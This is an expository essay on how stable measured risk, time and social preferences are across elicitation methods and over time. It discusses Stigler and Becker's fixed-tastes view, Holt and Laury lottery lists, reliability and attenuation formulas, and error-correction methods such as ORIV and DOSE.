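# How Stable Measured Human Preferences Are Across Elicitation Methods and Over Time

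## The claim that preferences are stable, and how it can be tested

Economists describe a person's attitudes with a few numbers, called preference parameters. A risk-aversion coefficient measures how much the person dislikes uncertainty about money, and a discount rate measures how much less a reward is worth to them when it comes later. Economists use these parameters in models of choice to predict what the person will buy, save or insure. In most of this work, they assume that the parameters stay the same, so they explain changes in behaviour by changes in prices or income rather than in tastes. They have only fairly recently begun to check this assumption by measuring the same people's preferences twice, or by two methods.

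Suppose Anna takes part in such a study. The experimenter offers her either 100 euros for sure or a coin toss that pays 200 euros or nothing. The two offers are worth the same on average, and Anna takes the sure money. She still takes it when the experimenter lowers the sure amount to 80 euros, so she seems cautious. An hour later, she rates her general willingness to take risks on a questionnaire and circles 8 on a scale from 0 (not at all willing) to 10 (very willing). Her choices and her rating point in opposite directions, so it is unclear which of them reflects her preference.

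Anna may have misread the lottery task. She may be bold on a mountain and careful with money, in which case both results are right and "risk preference" is too broad a name for either. Or she may have had no settled attitude to report and formed one each time from the cues in the question, which psychologists call a constructed preference. Slovic (1995) went further in *The construction of preference*, arguing that if different elicitation methods (the tasks or questions researchers use to obtain a preference) produce different rankings of the same options, it is unclear in what sense the preference exists at all.

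*Challenges in Research on Preferences and Personality Traits* (Golsteyn and Schildberg-Hörisch, 2017) treats risk, time and social preferences as the key dimensions of economic preference. Risk preferences describe how much risk a person is willing to take, as when a saver chooses between a bank deposit and shares. Time preferences describe how a person trades off earlier and later rewards, such as spending a bonus on a holiday or paying it into a pension. Social preferences reflect altruism or envy, and can affect how much a diner tips a waiter she will never meet again. Measured preferences matter in practice because they correlate with how people live. More patient people on average get more education and earn more, and people who are more willing to take risks are more likely to be self-employed, own stocks and smoke.

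### Why economists hold tastes fixed

In the classic defence of the assumption, *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed that tastes neither change capriciously over time nor differ importantly between people. They objected to economists' usual practice of attributing differences in behaviour to differences in taste and looking no further. They wanted economists to keep searching for differences in prices or incomes, however well hidden.

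To make this workable, they assumed that households have tastes for what they called commodities, which a household makes from goods, time and skill, rather than for the goods themselves. For example, a concert ticket, a free evening and a trained ear together produce "music appreciation". Music appreciation can't be bought directly, but it has a shadow price, which is the money and time the household needs to produce one more unit. Tastes for commodities can then stay the same for everybody while shadow prices vary from person to person and from year to year.

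Addiction is the obvious trouble for such a view, since the more a person consumes, the more they seem to want. Stigler and Becker began with a harmless case, the listener whose love of good music grows with hearing it. Her utility depends on music appreciation and on everything else, and the formula never changes. She produces appreciation from listening time and from skill, which they called consumption capital. Her skill at any age depends on how much music she has already taken in, and also on her education. More skill means that an hour of listening yields more appreciation. The shadow price of one unit at a given age is then

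shadow price = w / MP − A

where w is her wage (the value of an hour), MP is the appreciation that one more hour yields, and A is the value of the time that today's listening will save her later by building skill. If an hour is worth 20 euros to her and yields one unit when she is a beginner, a unit costs 20 euros, leaving A aside. When practice has raised the yield to two units, it costs 10. She consumes more because music appreciation has become cheaper for her. The term A shrinks as she ages, since fewer years remain in which the skill can pay off, so the price may rise again late in life and the "addiction" may weaken.

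For heroin the signs reverse. The commodity is euphoria, and past use reduces the capital that produces it, so A becomes a cost that the user adds to the price. Euphoria grows more expensive with exposure, and the user consumes less of it. Heroin use can still rise, because each unit of euphoria takes more heroin. If a unit takes one dose at first and two doses later, a user who cuts back from 10 units to 8 goes from 10 doses to 16, while a user who cuts back to 4 units goes from 10 doses to 8. Only the first looks like an addict, because that user responds less strongly to price. Stigler and Becker therefore argued that a weak response to price produces the addiction, whereas most people suppose that addiction produces the weak response. They predicted that a tax would do little to reduce addicts' use of a harmfully addictive good and much more to reduce the use of a beneficially addictive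 one.

"De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum" (Stigler and Becker, 1977) explains apparent changes of taste without assuming that preferences change. It argues that advertising changes what consumers believe they get from a product, and so its effective price. It also argues that old people keep their habits in a changing world because they have few years left to benefit from the effort of learning new ones.

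The explanation is clever, and its prediction about taxes gives it some empirical content. But nobody observes "euphoric capital" directly, and Stigler and Becker offered no estimates of it. They also assumed that the heroin user has a good deal of foresight. In their model, a person who correctly anticipates the harm and uses heroin anyway is better off than if they had been stopped. A skeptic could argue that the craving itself grew, and growth in use alone would not show which explanation is right.

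Stigler and Becker wrote that their thesis does not permit direct proof, and that economists should choose between the two views of taste by asking which explains more. Near the end they even called the hypothesis trivial, since it amounts to an instruction to apply standard economic logic as widely as possible. This makes it a methodological rule about where to look when behaviour changes, and such a rule can be useful or not without anyone having found that tastes are constant.

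Jacobs (2016), in *Accounting for Changing Tastes*, shows that the same behavior can be explained by either stable or changing tastes. A person buys ice cream in July and winter boots in January, at the same prices and on the same income. An economist can say that her tastes changed with the season, or can include the weather in her utility function and say that her tastes are constant. If no observed factor explains the change, the economist can still suppose that an unobserved one did, and Jacobs gives Stigler and Becker's human capital as the prime example. He concludes that whether preferences are stable is, strictly speaking, a matter of definition. He also credits Robert Michael and Becker with a fair reply, that a theory in which tastes change freely can also explain anything if it doesn't specify how and why they change. Both objections seem logically right to me, and economists can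 address both by specifying in advance what may vary and what may not.

Milton Friedman gave a more modest defence. In a passage that Jacobs quotes, he described fixed wants as mainly a division of labour in which psychologists study how wants form and economists trace what follows from any given set of wants. On this view, economists can take wants as given without claiming that they are constant. Stigler and Becker objected to passing hard problems to a neighbouring discipline in this way. Friedman's defence also means that if psychologists find that wants shift within the period an economist is modelling, the economist has to take that finding into account.

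Neither defence covers what later researchers measured. Stigler and Becker said they had not taken up risk preference. They doubted that time preference had helped explain any significant behaviour, and noted that their assumption, applied consistently, implies a discount rate of zero. They also held that people have much the same preferences, whereas ranking people by risk aversion presupposes that they differ. Empirical work kept the assumption that each person's own parameter stays the same, but allowed parameters to differ between people.

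### Four meanings of "stable"

Calling preferences stable can mean that each person's score, the group average, or the ranking of people within the group stays the same. For example, four people might rate their willingness to take risks at 2, 4, 6 and 8. If they answer 1, 3, 5 and 7 ten years later, every score has changed and the average has fallen from 5 to 4, but their ranking is the same. If they instead answer 8, 6, 4 and 2, the average is still 5, but their ranking has reversed.

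Economic theory uses the strictest meaning of stability, that a person's preference keeps the same absolute value. As Golsteyn and Schildberg-Hörisch explain, an economist who holds this view and sees no change in incentives or constraints attributes any change in a measured preference to error, so no evidence can count against the assumption. Researchers can make it testable by estimating how much scores vary by chance. A change in a person's score well beyond that variation then counts against it. In *Are Risk Preferences Stable?*, Schildberg-Hörisch (2018) concluded from several strands of research that risk preferences are moderately stable, but not stable enough to meet this strict definition.

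Psychologists usually make a weaker claim, rank-order stability, which means that people keep their positions relative to one another even if everyone's level shifts. The claim fails if people change rank more often than random error would produce, for example if cautious people become bolder than those who were once bolder than them. Mata, Frey and colleagues (2018), in *Risk Preference*, compare this with intelligence. A night without sleep or old age lowers performance, but the ranking among people born at the same time holds for decades.

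Stability can also refer to a group's average. A mean-level change, such as a fall in the average willingness to take risks as people age, is evidence against this kind of stability. A steady average is weak evidence that individuals are stable, because opposite changes cancel out. Drichoutis and Vassilopoulos (2018), in *Intertemporal stability of survey-based measures of risk and time preferences*, followed a panel through three waves between 2013 and 2015 with six survey measures, and found remarkable stability in the aggregate but not in individuals. That pattern is adequate for an insurer forecasting total demand, but not for an adviser choosing a portfolio for one client.

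In the remaining sense, the one Stigler and Becker had in mind, a preference is stable if it is a constant function of changing circumstances. Anna might become more cautious whenever she loses a job and less cautious again when she finds one, by the same amount each time. Her attitude would change according to a fixed rule. To test this, a researcher has to list the relevant circumstances beforehand. If Anna's circumstances on that list are the same on two occasions but her attitude differs by more than measurement error can explain, her attitude is not a constant function of those circumstances. If the researcher may add to the list afterwards, no observation can refute the claim, which is the difficulty Jacobs raised. Schildberg-Hörisch proposes a definition between this one and the strict one, in which a preference parameter is a distribution with a fairly stable mean, plus systematic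 variation with age, economic shocks or passing states such as stress.

### What researchers measure

The claim that preferences are stable means that they stay the same over time and do not depend on how someone asks about them. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (2012), in *The Causes of Preference Reversal*, call the second part procedure invariance, the assumption in models of rational choice that logically equivalent elicitation methods reveal the same preference. If Anna chooses lottery A over lottery B, she should also put a higher price on A when asked what each is worth to her. Pricing B higher would violate procedure invariance, provided that she answered carefully and her tastes did not change in between.

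As Jacobs points out, nobody can test stability and rationality separately, because we can observe preferences only through what people do. When Anna's choices conflict, either her preference changed or she chose inconsistently, or both. A short gap between the two questions makes a changed preference less plausible but does not rule it out.

Her lottery choice and her questionnaire answer are less closely linked. The theory of choice does not require someone who prefers 80 euros to a coin toss to circle a low number on a scale of general boldness, so strictly speaking, her two results do not violate procedure invariance. But they do raise the question of whether both reflect the same attitude.

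Some AI methods also rely on the assumption that a preference lies behind people's answers. The AI system tries to use a person's choices or ratings to infer a latent reward, which is a hidden function that scores outcomes by how much the person wants them.

For risk, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, sort the instruments into three kinds:

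- A behavioural measure is a score from choices in a set task, usually with real money at stake. It can be the percentage of risky lotteries a person picks, or the average number of times they pump up a simulated balloon that may burst.
- A propensity measure is a person's own rating of how willing they are to take risks, in general or in one area of life. Anna's 8 is one.
- A frequency measure is a self-report of how often a person does something risky, for example how many times they drank alcohol in the past seven days.

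Each of the three kinds of measure has a weakness that the others partly avoid. Scores from lottery tasks are comparable because everyone faces the same options, but those options are mostly about money. In the 358 measures that Bagaïni and colleagues collected, the behavioural ones covered 4 of 14 areas of life, against 9 for propensity measures (self-ratings) and 8 for frequency measures. Frequency measures concern real conduct, but conduct depends on opportunity, so a person with no money to gamble will report little gambling whatever their attitude to risk. Self-ratings depend on whom people compare themselves with. Anna may call herself an 8 because she is thinking of her timid sisters, while a mountain guide with the same habits may call himself a 4. Economists have also long suspected that unpaid self-descriptions are uninformative, because people lose nothing by answering inaccurately.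 Mata and colleagues reply that evidence, rather than the habits of a discipline, should decide which kind of measure is better.

### Reading a correlation

Most of that evidence consists of correlations, which range from −1 to 1. A correlation of 0 means the scores are unrelated, 1 means each score can be predicted exactly from the other, and a negative value means high scores on one measure go with low scores on the other. A test-retest correlation relates people's scores on the same measure on two occasions. Convergent validity is the degree to which different measures of the same supposed preference correlate with each other. Both depend on people's relative positions within a group, so neither changes when everyone's score shifts by the same amount. This is why the four people who each dropped by one point have a test-retest correlation of exactly 1.

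Researchers use rules of thumb to judge whether a measure is good enough. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability of three uncertainty preference measures* (2025) cites 0.5 as the minimum for convergent validity and 0.8 as evidence of test-retest reliability, usually over one or two weeks. Golsteyn and Schildberg-Hörisch mention 0.7 as a possible threshold for retests over short periods. These thresholds are conventions, and they are less demanding than they sound when applied to a single person.

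Mõttus (2022), in *What Correlations Mean for Individual People*, illustrates this by dividing people into a bottom, middle and top third on each measure and counting how many land in the same third twice. At a correlation of 0.5, about 55% of those in the bottom third on one measure are also in the bottom third on the other, and 14% are in the top third. The other entries in the table below are based on Mõttus's assumption that scores on both measures follow a bell curve. The last column gives the range on the second measure that holds the middle 80% of people who rank 10th of 100 on the first, counting from the most cautious.

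| Correlation | Bottom third both times | Bottom third, then top third | Second rank of a person first ranked 10th of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 10th to 90th |
| 0.1 | 37% | 29% | 8th to 87th |
| 0.5 | 55% | 14% | 4th to 68th |
| 0.8 | 72% | 3% | 4th to 40th |

A correlation of 0.1 is close to useless for predicting where one person will rank. At 0.5, which is about the correlation between the heights of parents and their children, a very cautious person will probably stay on the cautious side, though it would not be very surprising if they ranked well past the middle. Even at 0.8, more than a quarter of the people in the bottom third on the first measurement are outside it on the second. People in the middle are even harder to place. Mõttus finds that at 0.5, only 38% of them stay in the middle third. Small correlations can still be useful for large groups, where a small change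 in the odds affects many people.

You can't tell from a low correlation alone what caused it. Random error in the scores lowers a correlation (researchers call this attenuation), and so does real change after a shock or with age, or a second measure that captures a different attitude. But the size of the correlation does affect how unusual Anna is, with lottery choices in the most cautious third and self-ratings in the boldest third. If the two measures correlate at 0.8, her combination is rare and needs its own explanation. If they correlate at 0.1, nearly three in ten of the most cautious lottery players will also rate themselves in the boldest third.

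## How a task turns answers into a score, and how error enters

A careless answer might explain why Anna looks cautious in the lottery task and bold on the questionnaire. How much one answer can change her score depends on how the experimenter calculates the score from her choices. Perhaps the most popular way to score risk aversion uses a list of ten choices that Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, gave to 212 people, mostly students.

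### A list of ten lotteries

In each row of the list, the participant picks one of two lotteries. Option A, the safer one, pays $2.00 or $1.60, and option B pays $3.85 or $0.10. Within a row, both options give the same chance of the higher prize, and this chance rises from 10% in row 1 to 100% in row 10. At the end, the experimenter draws one row at random and plays the participant's chosen lottery from that row for real money.

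| Row | Chance of the higher prize | Average payoff of A | Average payoff of B | Risk-aversion coefficient if the person first picks B here | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $1.64 | $0.48 | below −0.95 | 1% (rows 1 and 2 together) |
| 2 | 20% | $1.68 | $0.85 | below −0.95 | as above |
| 3 | 30% | $1.72 | $1.23 | −0.95 to −0.49 | 1% |
| 4 | 40% | $1.76 | $1.60 | −0.49 to −0.15 | 6% |
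| 5 | 50% | $1.80 | $1.98 | −0.15 to 0.15 | 26% |
| 6 | 60% | $1.84 | $2.35 | 0.15 to 0.41 | 26% |
| 7 | 70% | $1.88 | $2.73 | 0.41 to 0.68 | 23% |
| 8 | 80% | $1.92 | $3.10 | 0.68 to 0.97 | 13% |
| 9 | 90% | $1.96 | $3.48 | 0.97 to 1.37 | 3% |
| 10 | 100% | $2.00 | $3.85 | above 1.37 | 1% |

A risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average payoff, picks A in the first four rows and switches to B in row 5. A more cautious person switches later. Even the most cautious person should switch by row 10, where A is certain to pay $2.00 and B $3.85. About two thirds of the participants picked A more than four times.

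To get from the switching row to a coefficient, researchers usually assume constant relative risk aversion. Under this assumption, a payoff of x dollars is worth

u(x) = x^(1 − r) / (1 − r)

to the person, where r is the risk-aversion coefficient. (At r = 1 the natural logarithm replaces the formula.) If r is 0, every extra dollar is worth the same. If r is positive, each extra dollar is worth less than the one before, so a chance of $3.85 does less to make up for the danger of getting only 10 cents. A negative r describes someone who likes risk.

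For someone with r = 0.5, the value of a payoff is proportional to its square root. In row 6, option A is worth 0.6 × √2.00 + 0.4 × √1.60 = 1.35 to her, and option B is worth 0.6 × √3.85 + 0.4 × √0.10 = 1.30, so she still picks A. In row 7 the values are 1.37 and 1.47, and she switches. Everyone whose coefficient lies between 0.41 and 0.68 switches in row 7, so the list can't distinguish between them.

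Suppose Anna fills in the list. She earlier chose 80 euros over a coin toss for 200 euros or nothing, which puts her coefficient above 0.24 under this formula. That fits a switch in row 6, which implies a coefficient between 0.15 and 0.41. But she misreads row 6, picks A there too and switches in row 7. The midpoint of her range rises from 0.28 to 0.545, which lowers the estimated value of the coin toss to her from about 76 euros to about 44. Her rank also changes a lot, because three quarters of the participants switched in rows 5, 6 or 7. Counting from the boldest, she moves from about 47th to about 72nd out of 100.

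If the experimenter draws row 6, the mistake costs her 51 cents on average, and the chance of that draw is one in ten. Real money gives people a reason to think about their answers, but in the rows that determine the score, a mistake lowers expected earnings by only about five cents.

### Lists of dates, and gifts to strangers

Researchers often measure time preference with a similar list. Anna chooses between 100 euros today and a larger sum in a year, which rises from 105 euros to 110, 120, 130 and 150. If she first agrees to wait at 120, her annual discount rate is between 10% and 20%. If she carelessly took the 100 euros in that row, her measured rate would be between 20% and 30%.

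These rates assume that 120 euros are worth 1.2 times as much to her as 100 euros. If her r is positive, they are worth less, because her utility function is curved. Suppose 120 euros is the smallest sum she would wait for. Her discount rate is 20% with r = 0, 14% with r = 0.28, and 9% with r = 0.545. An economist who ignores curvature therefore overstates her impatience. An economist who uses her lottery answers to correct for it carries any errors in those answers into the discount rate, so her slip in row 6 makes her look more patient.

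In a dictator game, the participant receives a sum of money, such as 10 euros, and decides how much to give to a stranger, who has no say. The usual score is the share given, which can also serve as a preference parameter. If the participant's utility is (1 − a) × ln(money kept) + a × ln(money given), she maximizes it by giving the share a. A gift of 2 euros then implies a = 0.2, and giving one euro more raises the estimate by half, to 0.3.

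Because each player gives only one answer in the game, the experimenter can't detect mistakes by looking for inconsistent choices. When people who care only about themselves make a mistake, it looks like generosity, because they can't give less than nothing. Someone who picked a whole number of euros from 0 to 10 at random would give away 5 on average and would seem very altruistic.

### What else affects the score

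Any list rounds people's scores, because the experimenter sees only the row in which someone switches, but this rounding matters little. Perez, Hollard and Vranceanu (2021), in *How Serious is the Measurement-Error Problem in Risk-Aversion Tasks?*, simulated 100,000 samples of 100 people whose risk attitude had a true effect of 0.25 on some outcome. When they rounded the scores down to whole rows, the average estimate of the effect fell to 0.23. When they instead added random error of the size found in real data, it fell to 0.14.

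Some participants switch more than once. In Holt and Laury's first round, 28 of the 212 went back to A after picking B, and in the last round 14 did. No single coefficient can explain such answers. Holt and Laury counted the safe choices, which gives someone who picks A in rows 1 to 4 and again in row 6 the same score as someone who picks A in rows 1 to 5. Leaving these people out typically changed the averages by less than 0.2 rows, although an individual's score could still be quite inaccurate.

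The size of the prizes matters more. Under constant relative risk aversion, people should switch in the same row if the experimenter multiplies every prize by the same number. When Holt and Laury multiplied the prizes by 20 and paid them out, the average number of safe choices rose from 5.2 to 6.0. With prizes 90 times as large, it rose from 5.3 to 7.2, then fell to 5.5 when the prizes returned to their original size. Increasing hypothetical prizes had no such effect. The low-stakes list always came first in these sessions, so Holt and Laury later collected new data without order effects. Scores from two studies may therefore differ because of the stakes, even if every participant answers without error.

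The layout of the list can also influence people who are unsure where to switch, because they may settle for a row near the middle. In this list, the middle implies a coefficient of about 0 to 0.4, which looks like a sensible attitude to risk. If the experimenter removes a few rows from one end, the middle moves, and so do these people's coefficients.

Limited numeracy can also introduce error. To compare the options in row 5 by their averages, a participant has to weight four prizes by their probabilities, and Holt and Laury's instructions did not give these averages. People who find this calculation hard will probably make more mistakes, and those mistakes may not cancel out.

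### How random answers can look like a taste for risk

A participant who tosses a coin in each of the ten rows picks A five times on average, and five A choices give a coefficient between 0.15 and 0.41. A careful participant who dislikes risk and picks A seven times gets a coefficient between 0.68 and 0.97. The coin-tosser therefore seems more willing to take risks, though she paid no attention to them.

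Occasional carelessness has a smaller effect of the same kind. If the person with seven safe choices gets each row wrong with a probability of 30%, she will pick A in 7 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.3 = 5.8 rows on average. A person who would pick A three times without errors will average 4.2 with the same error rate. Random mistakes therefore pull scores towards the middle of the list, and the design of the list determines which risk attitude a middle score indicates. If the experimenter changes the prizes so that a risk-neutral person would pick A in seven rows rather than four, the coin-tosser still picks A five times on average but now counts as risk-seeking.

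Mistakes are unlikely to be equally common in all rows, since it is easier to confuse two options that are nearly equal in value. Holt and Laury allowed for this with a rule in which the probability of picking A is

P(A) = U_A^(1/µ) / (U_A^(1/µ) + U_B^(1/µ))

where U_A and U_B are the values of the two options to the person and µ is the amount of noise. As µ approaches 0, the person always picks the better option, and as it becomes very large, the choice becomes a coin toss. With µ = 0.1, a risk-neutral person picks the worse option about 28% of the time in rows 4 and 5, and almost never in rows 1 and 10. Holt and Laury estimated µ at 0.134 for their participants as a group.

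If error rates differ between groups, a researcher can mistake a difference in how carefully people answer for a difference in their attitudes to risk. Suppose people with lower cognitive ability answer more randomly. They will seem to like risk more than others do on a list where random answers look bold, and less on a list where random answers look cautious. Andersson and his co-authors (2016) found positive or negative correlations between cognitive ability and estimated risk preference depending on how they built the task. In *Robust Inference in Risk Elicitation Tasks*, Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2020) concluded that cognitive ability is related to noisy behaviour rather than to risk preference. Age and education were also strongly related to noise. Personality traits were less strongly related to it, and their correlations with risk preference were more robust. A comparison of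 risk attitudes between groups such as graduates and early school leavers is therefore suspect if it relies on a single list.

### True scores and random error

To find out how much of a score is error, researchers need a model of it. In the true-score model, each measurement is the sum of a true score, which stays the same, and an error. For two measurements of the same person,

x₁ = x* + e₁
x₂ = x* + e₂

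where x* is the true score and e₁ and e₂ are the errors. The model assumes that the errors average zero and are unrelated to the true score and to each other. Reliability is then the share of the variance (the usual measure of how much scores spread out) that comes from true scores:

reliability = Var(x*) / (Var(x*) + Var(e))

Nobody observes x*, but subtracting one measurement from the other cancels it. The difference contains only the two errors, so Var(e) is half the variance of x₁ − x₂.

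Perez and colleagues applied this to 175 participants who had filled in Holt and Laury's list near the start of a session and again at the end. The error variance was 0.88 and the true-score variance was 1.07, so error made up about 45% of the variance in scores and reliability was about 0.55. A second method, which accounted for rounding, gave 43% error. An error variance of 0.88 means that a typical error is just under one row, so Anna's slip in row 6 was of ordinary size.

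They repeated the calculation for three other kinds of task. In one, participants give up part of the prize for a better chance of winning, and in another they pick from a panel of lotteries in which bigger prizes are less likely. In the third they collect boxes for money, knowing that one of 100 boxes contains a bomb that wipes out their earnings. Across 16 datasets, error made up about 35% to 60% of the variance, and no task was clearly better than the others. The datasets come from only four groups of people, 522 in all, so their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than agreement among 16 separate groups would be.

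All these people took both measurements in one session, so a real change in attitude is unlikely to explain the differences. That is the main advantage of a quick retest. Over months or years, the same calculation would count real change as error.

The assumption that everyone's errors come from the same distribution looks doubtful. Holt and Laury reported that almost half of those who had faced large real prizes made the same number of safe choices in the first and last rounds, about as many moved by one row, and very few moved further. With so few larger moves, the variance that Perez and colleagues calculated from largely the same participants is possible only if those moves were very large, probably three to five rows. So some people's scores may be quite accurate and others nearly worthless, with a reliability of 0.55 as a kind of average.

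The name "true score" is also misleading, because in this model whatever a person repeats counts as true. Someone who always switches in the middle of a list because the middle feels safe will do so on both occasions, which raises the task's reliability. Researchers call this person-by-method variance, meaning lasting differences between people that appear under one elicitation method and not under another. High reliability therefore shows that a task measures something lasting in people, but this may not be their attitude to risk.

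### How error lowers a correlation

The formula for attenuation, the lowering of a correlation by random error, is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Suppose the attitudes measured by Anna's lottery task and her questionnaire have a true correlation of 0.5. If the lottery list has a reliability of 0.55 and the self-rating has an assumed reliability of 0.7, a researcher would observe a correlation of 0.5 × √(0.55 × 0.7) = 0.31. If two tasks each have a reliability of 0.5, their scores will correlate at no more than 0.5, the usual minimum for convergent validity, even if both measure exactly the same attitude.

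The formula also shows how much of a low correlation error can explain. If the observed correlation between Anna's two measures were 0.1, dividing by the same square root would give a true correlation of 0.16. Error alone could reduce a perfect correlation to 0.1 only if both measures had a reliability of about 0.1, far below anything that Perez and colleagues found. Very low correlations between tasks and questionnaires therefore need some further explanation.

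Error also weakens predictions of behaviour. In simulations by Perez and colleagues, it cut the estimated effect of risk attitude on an outcome to a little over half its true size. Larger samples did not correct this, but they did make the effect easier to detect. With 100 people and a true effect of 0.25, the estimate was statistically significant at the 5% level in 71% of samples with true scores, but in only 45% with noisy, rounded ones. With 200 people, the figures were 95% and 74%. Schneider and Sutter (2026), in *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior*, mention measurement error as a possible reason for the mixed results on how risk aversion relates to behaviour outside the laboratory.

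A noisy measure can create false findings too. Suppose women are on average slightly more risk-averse than men, and a researcher wants to know whether men and women with the same risk attitude differ in some other behaviour. If the measure of risk attitude is half noise, controlling for it will remove only part of risk attitude's influence, and the rest will show up as an effect of gender.

### Why a dependable effect can rank people badly

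Reliability depends on the size of the errors relative to how much people's true scores differ. If the error variance is 1 and the variance of true scores is 4, reliability is 0.8. If people are more alike and the variance of their true scores is 0.25, the same error variance gives a reliability of 0.2.

Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2018) pointed out in *The Reliability Paradox* that tasks whose effects replicate easily can be poor at ranking people. Experimenters like tasks that produce the same effect in nearly everyone, because such effects are easy to replicate. But when everyone shows about the same effect, people's true scores differ little, and random error largely determines who ranks above whom. In the Stroop task, for example, people name the ink colour of a word, such as "red" printed in blue. Almost everyone is slower when the word and the ink conflict, so the task is very good at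 detecting that slowdown, but it can still be poor at showing who is slowed down most. Across seven classic laboratory tasks, Hedge and colleagues found reliabilities from 0 to 0.82, most of them surprisingly low for such commonly used tasks.

The same difficulty arises with Holt and Laury's largest prizes, which increased the average number of safe choices by about two rows. If every participant's true shift had been exactly two rows, the group effect would have been clear, but any measured differences in how far people moved would have been error. A researcher could not have used those differences to find out who is most sensitive to stakes.

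Perez and colleagues had the same 208 people choose from several panels of lotteries, each ranging from 1 euro for sure to a 10% chance of a large prize. That prize was 10.90 euros in one panel and 100 euros in another. The 10.90-euro panel had higher error variance (1.78 against 1.39) but also higher reliability (0.64 against 0.42), because its variance of true scores was about three times as large.

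A task's reliability therefore depends on the group that takes it. A list that ranks a cross-section of the population fairly well may rank students on one course badly, because they are more alike.

### Correcting with a second measurement

Two measurements of the same attitude can each help correct for error in the other. *Experimenting with Measurement Error* (Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv, 2019) develops this into a method for experimental data using instrumental variables, a standard technique in economics. An instrument is a variable related to the true score but not to the measurement error. If the errors on two occasions are independent, the second score is an instrument for the first.

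Suppose y is an outcome, such as the share of someone's savings that they hold in stocks. Using Cov for covariance, which measures how much two variables move together, the ordinary estimate of the effect of risk attitude on y is

Cov(y, x₁) / Var(x₁)

The errors have no relation to y, so they leave the top of the fraction alone. But they inflate the bottom, which makes the estimate too small. The corrected estimate is

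Cov(y, x₂) / Cov(x₁, x₂)

The two scores share only the true score, so the denominator of the corrected estimate, Cov(x₁, x₂), equals Var(x*). In the Holt and Laury data, Var(x₁) is about 1.95 and Cov(x₁, x₂) is about 1.07. If the true effect is 0.25, the numerator of both estimates is 0.27. Dividing it by Var(x₁) gives the ordinary estimate of 0.14, and dividing it by Cov(x₁, x₂) gives the corrected estimate of 0.25.

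A researcher could equally well swap the roles of x₁ and x₂, but would usually get a slightly different answer. Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv combine both versions into one estimate, using a method they call "obviously related instrumental variables", or ORIV. They applied it to the Caltech Cohort Study, which repeatedly surveys students at the California Institute of Technology and pays them according to their choices. They replicated three classic experiments and found that correcting for error changed the results substantially. For example, the correlations between four measures of risk preference became considerably larger. One replication examined why women enter competitions less often than men of equal ability, which earlier researchers had attributed partly to a distaste for competition itself. After the correction, differences in risk attitude and overconfidence could account for the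 gap. They warned that uncorrected error may lead a whole field to mistake poorly measured versions of known phenomena for new ones.

The correction removes the bias on average, but it makes estimates less precise, and a small study will still often miss a real effect. Perez and colleagues simulated studies of 100 people in which the true effect was 0.25. ORIV raised the average estimate from 0.14 to just over 0.25, but individual estimates varied more than they would have with true scores. Only 57% of them were statistically significant, compared with 71% for true scores. With 200 people, the figures were 85% and 95%.

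The correction also depends heavily on the assumption that the errors are independent. If Anna remembers her first answers and repeats them, or switches in the middle both times out of habit, her two errors are alike, so Cov(x₁, x₂) is too large and the correction is too weak. If she deliberately takes more risk the second time to balance her earlier caution, Cov(x₁, x₂) is too small and the correction is too strong. The errors can also be related to the error in the outcome y if y comes from another list with the same layout. Someone who favours the middle will do so in both lists, and the correction will then enlarge a correlation that comes partly from the layout.

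Real change between the two measurements can also lead to overcorrection. Suppose the reliability of a lottery list on any one day is 0.55, but some people's attitudes change over the following months, so the test-retest correlation is 0.44. A researcher who uses 0.44 as the reliability when correcting the list's correlation with a questionnaire from the same day will estimate a true correlation of 0.5 as 0.56. With low reliabilities and small samples, corrected correlations can exceed 1, which is impossible for true correlations. According to Perez and colleagues, the Caltech replications used measurements six months apart. This gap makes memory less of a problem than in a single session, but leaves more time for real change.

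### Asking better questions

Another approach is to reduce the error while the participant is still answering. Most rows in a fixed list are uninformative for any one person. A risk-neutral participant and one with r = 0.5 will both pick A in row 1 and B in row 10, so those rows don't distinguish them. Their answers differ in row 6, where the risk-neutral participant picks B and the other picks A.

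Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues use this idea in *Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE) for Estimating Economic Preference Parameters* to choose each question based on the previous answers. The experimenter starts with a model of preferences, such as the formula for constant relative risk aversion, and a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible values of the model's parameters. A computer picks the question whose answer should be most informative, updates the probabilities after the answer, and picks the next question.

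Suppose, for simplicity, that Anna's coefficient is either 0 or 0.5, with equal probability, and that she gives the wrong answer to any question one time in ten. The computer asks her the question in row 6, and she picks A. The probability that her coefficient is 0.5 rises from 50% to 90%. If she also picks A on a second question that separates the two cases equally well, the probability rises to about 99%. If she picks B on that question instead, it falls back to 50%, and the computer keeps asking. Later answers can therefore outweigh a mistake that would stay in the score if the list of questions were fixed.

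In simulations, Chapman and colleagues found that DOSE estimates were about twice as accurate as those from established methods. Simulations may favour a procedure if the simulated people behave as its model assumes, so evidence from real people matters more. In a representative survey of 2,000 Americans, who were paid according to their choices, DOSE estimates of risk and time preferences were more accurate and more stable over time than those from other methods, and the questions took less time. This suggests that the tasks caused at least some of the instability in older results.

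DOSE relies on the experimenter having the right model of both preferences and mistakes. If Anna always picks the option on the left when she is tired, and the model does not allow for this, the pattern will be counted as part of her attitude to risk. When there are few questions, the prior also pulls uncertain estimates towards the values that the experimenter thought likely beforehand, so people with unusual attitudes can look more ordinary than they are. If the prior is too narrow, people's estimates may stay close to it both times they are measured, making the levels seem more stable than the answers alone would justify.

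Differences in error models may also explain why studies disagree about whether risk aversion is related to cognitive ability. Chapman and colleagues reduced measurement error and found a stronger relationship than other methods had shown. Andersson and colleagues also accounted for error, but found that cognitive ability was related to noise, not to risk preference. Both findings depend on whom the researchers studied and how they separated mistakes from risk attitudes. A good test would be to give the same people DOSE and two lists on which random answers bias measured risk aversion in opposite directions. If the relationship is real, it should have the same sign in all three.

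## Risk preference measured again months or years later

If Anna repeats a lottery task after an hour and gets a different score, the difference is almost certainly measurement error. After ten years, part of the difference may be real change, because she may have had children or lost a job, and her attitude to risk may have shifted as a result. To find out how much is real change, researchers need retests over many intervals.

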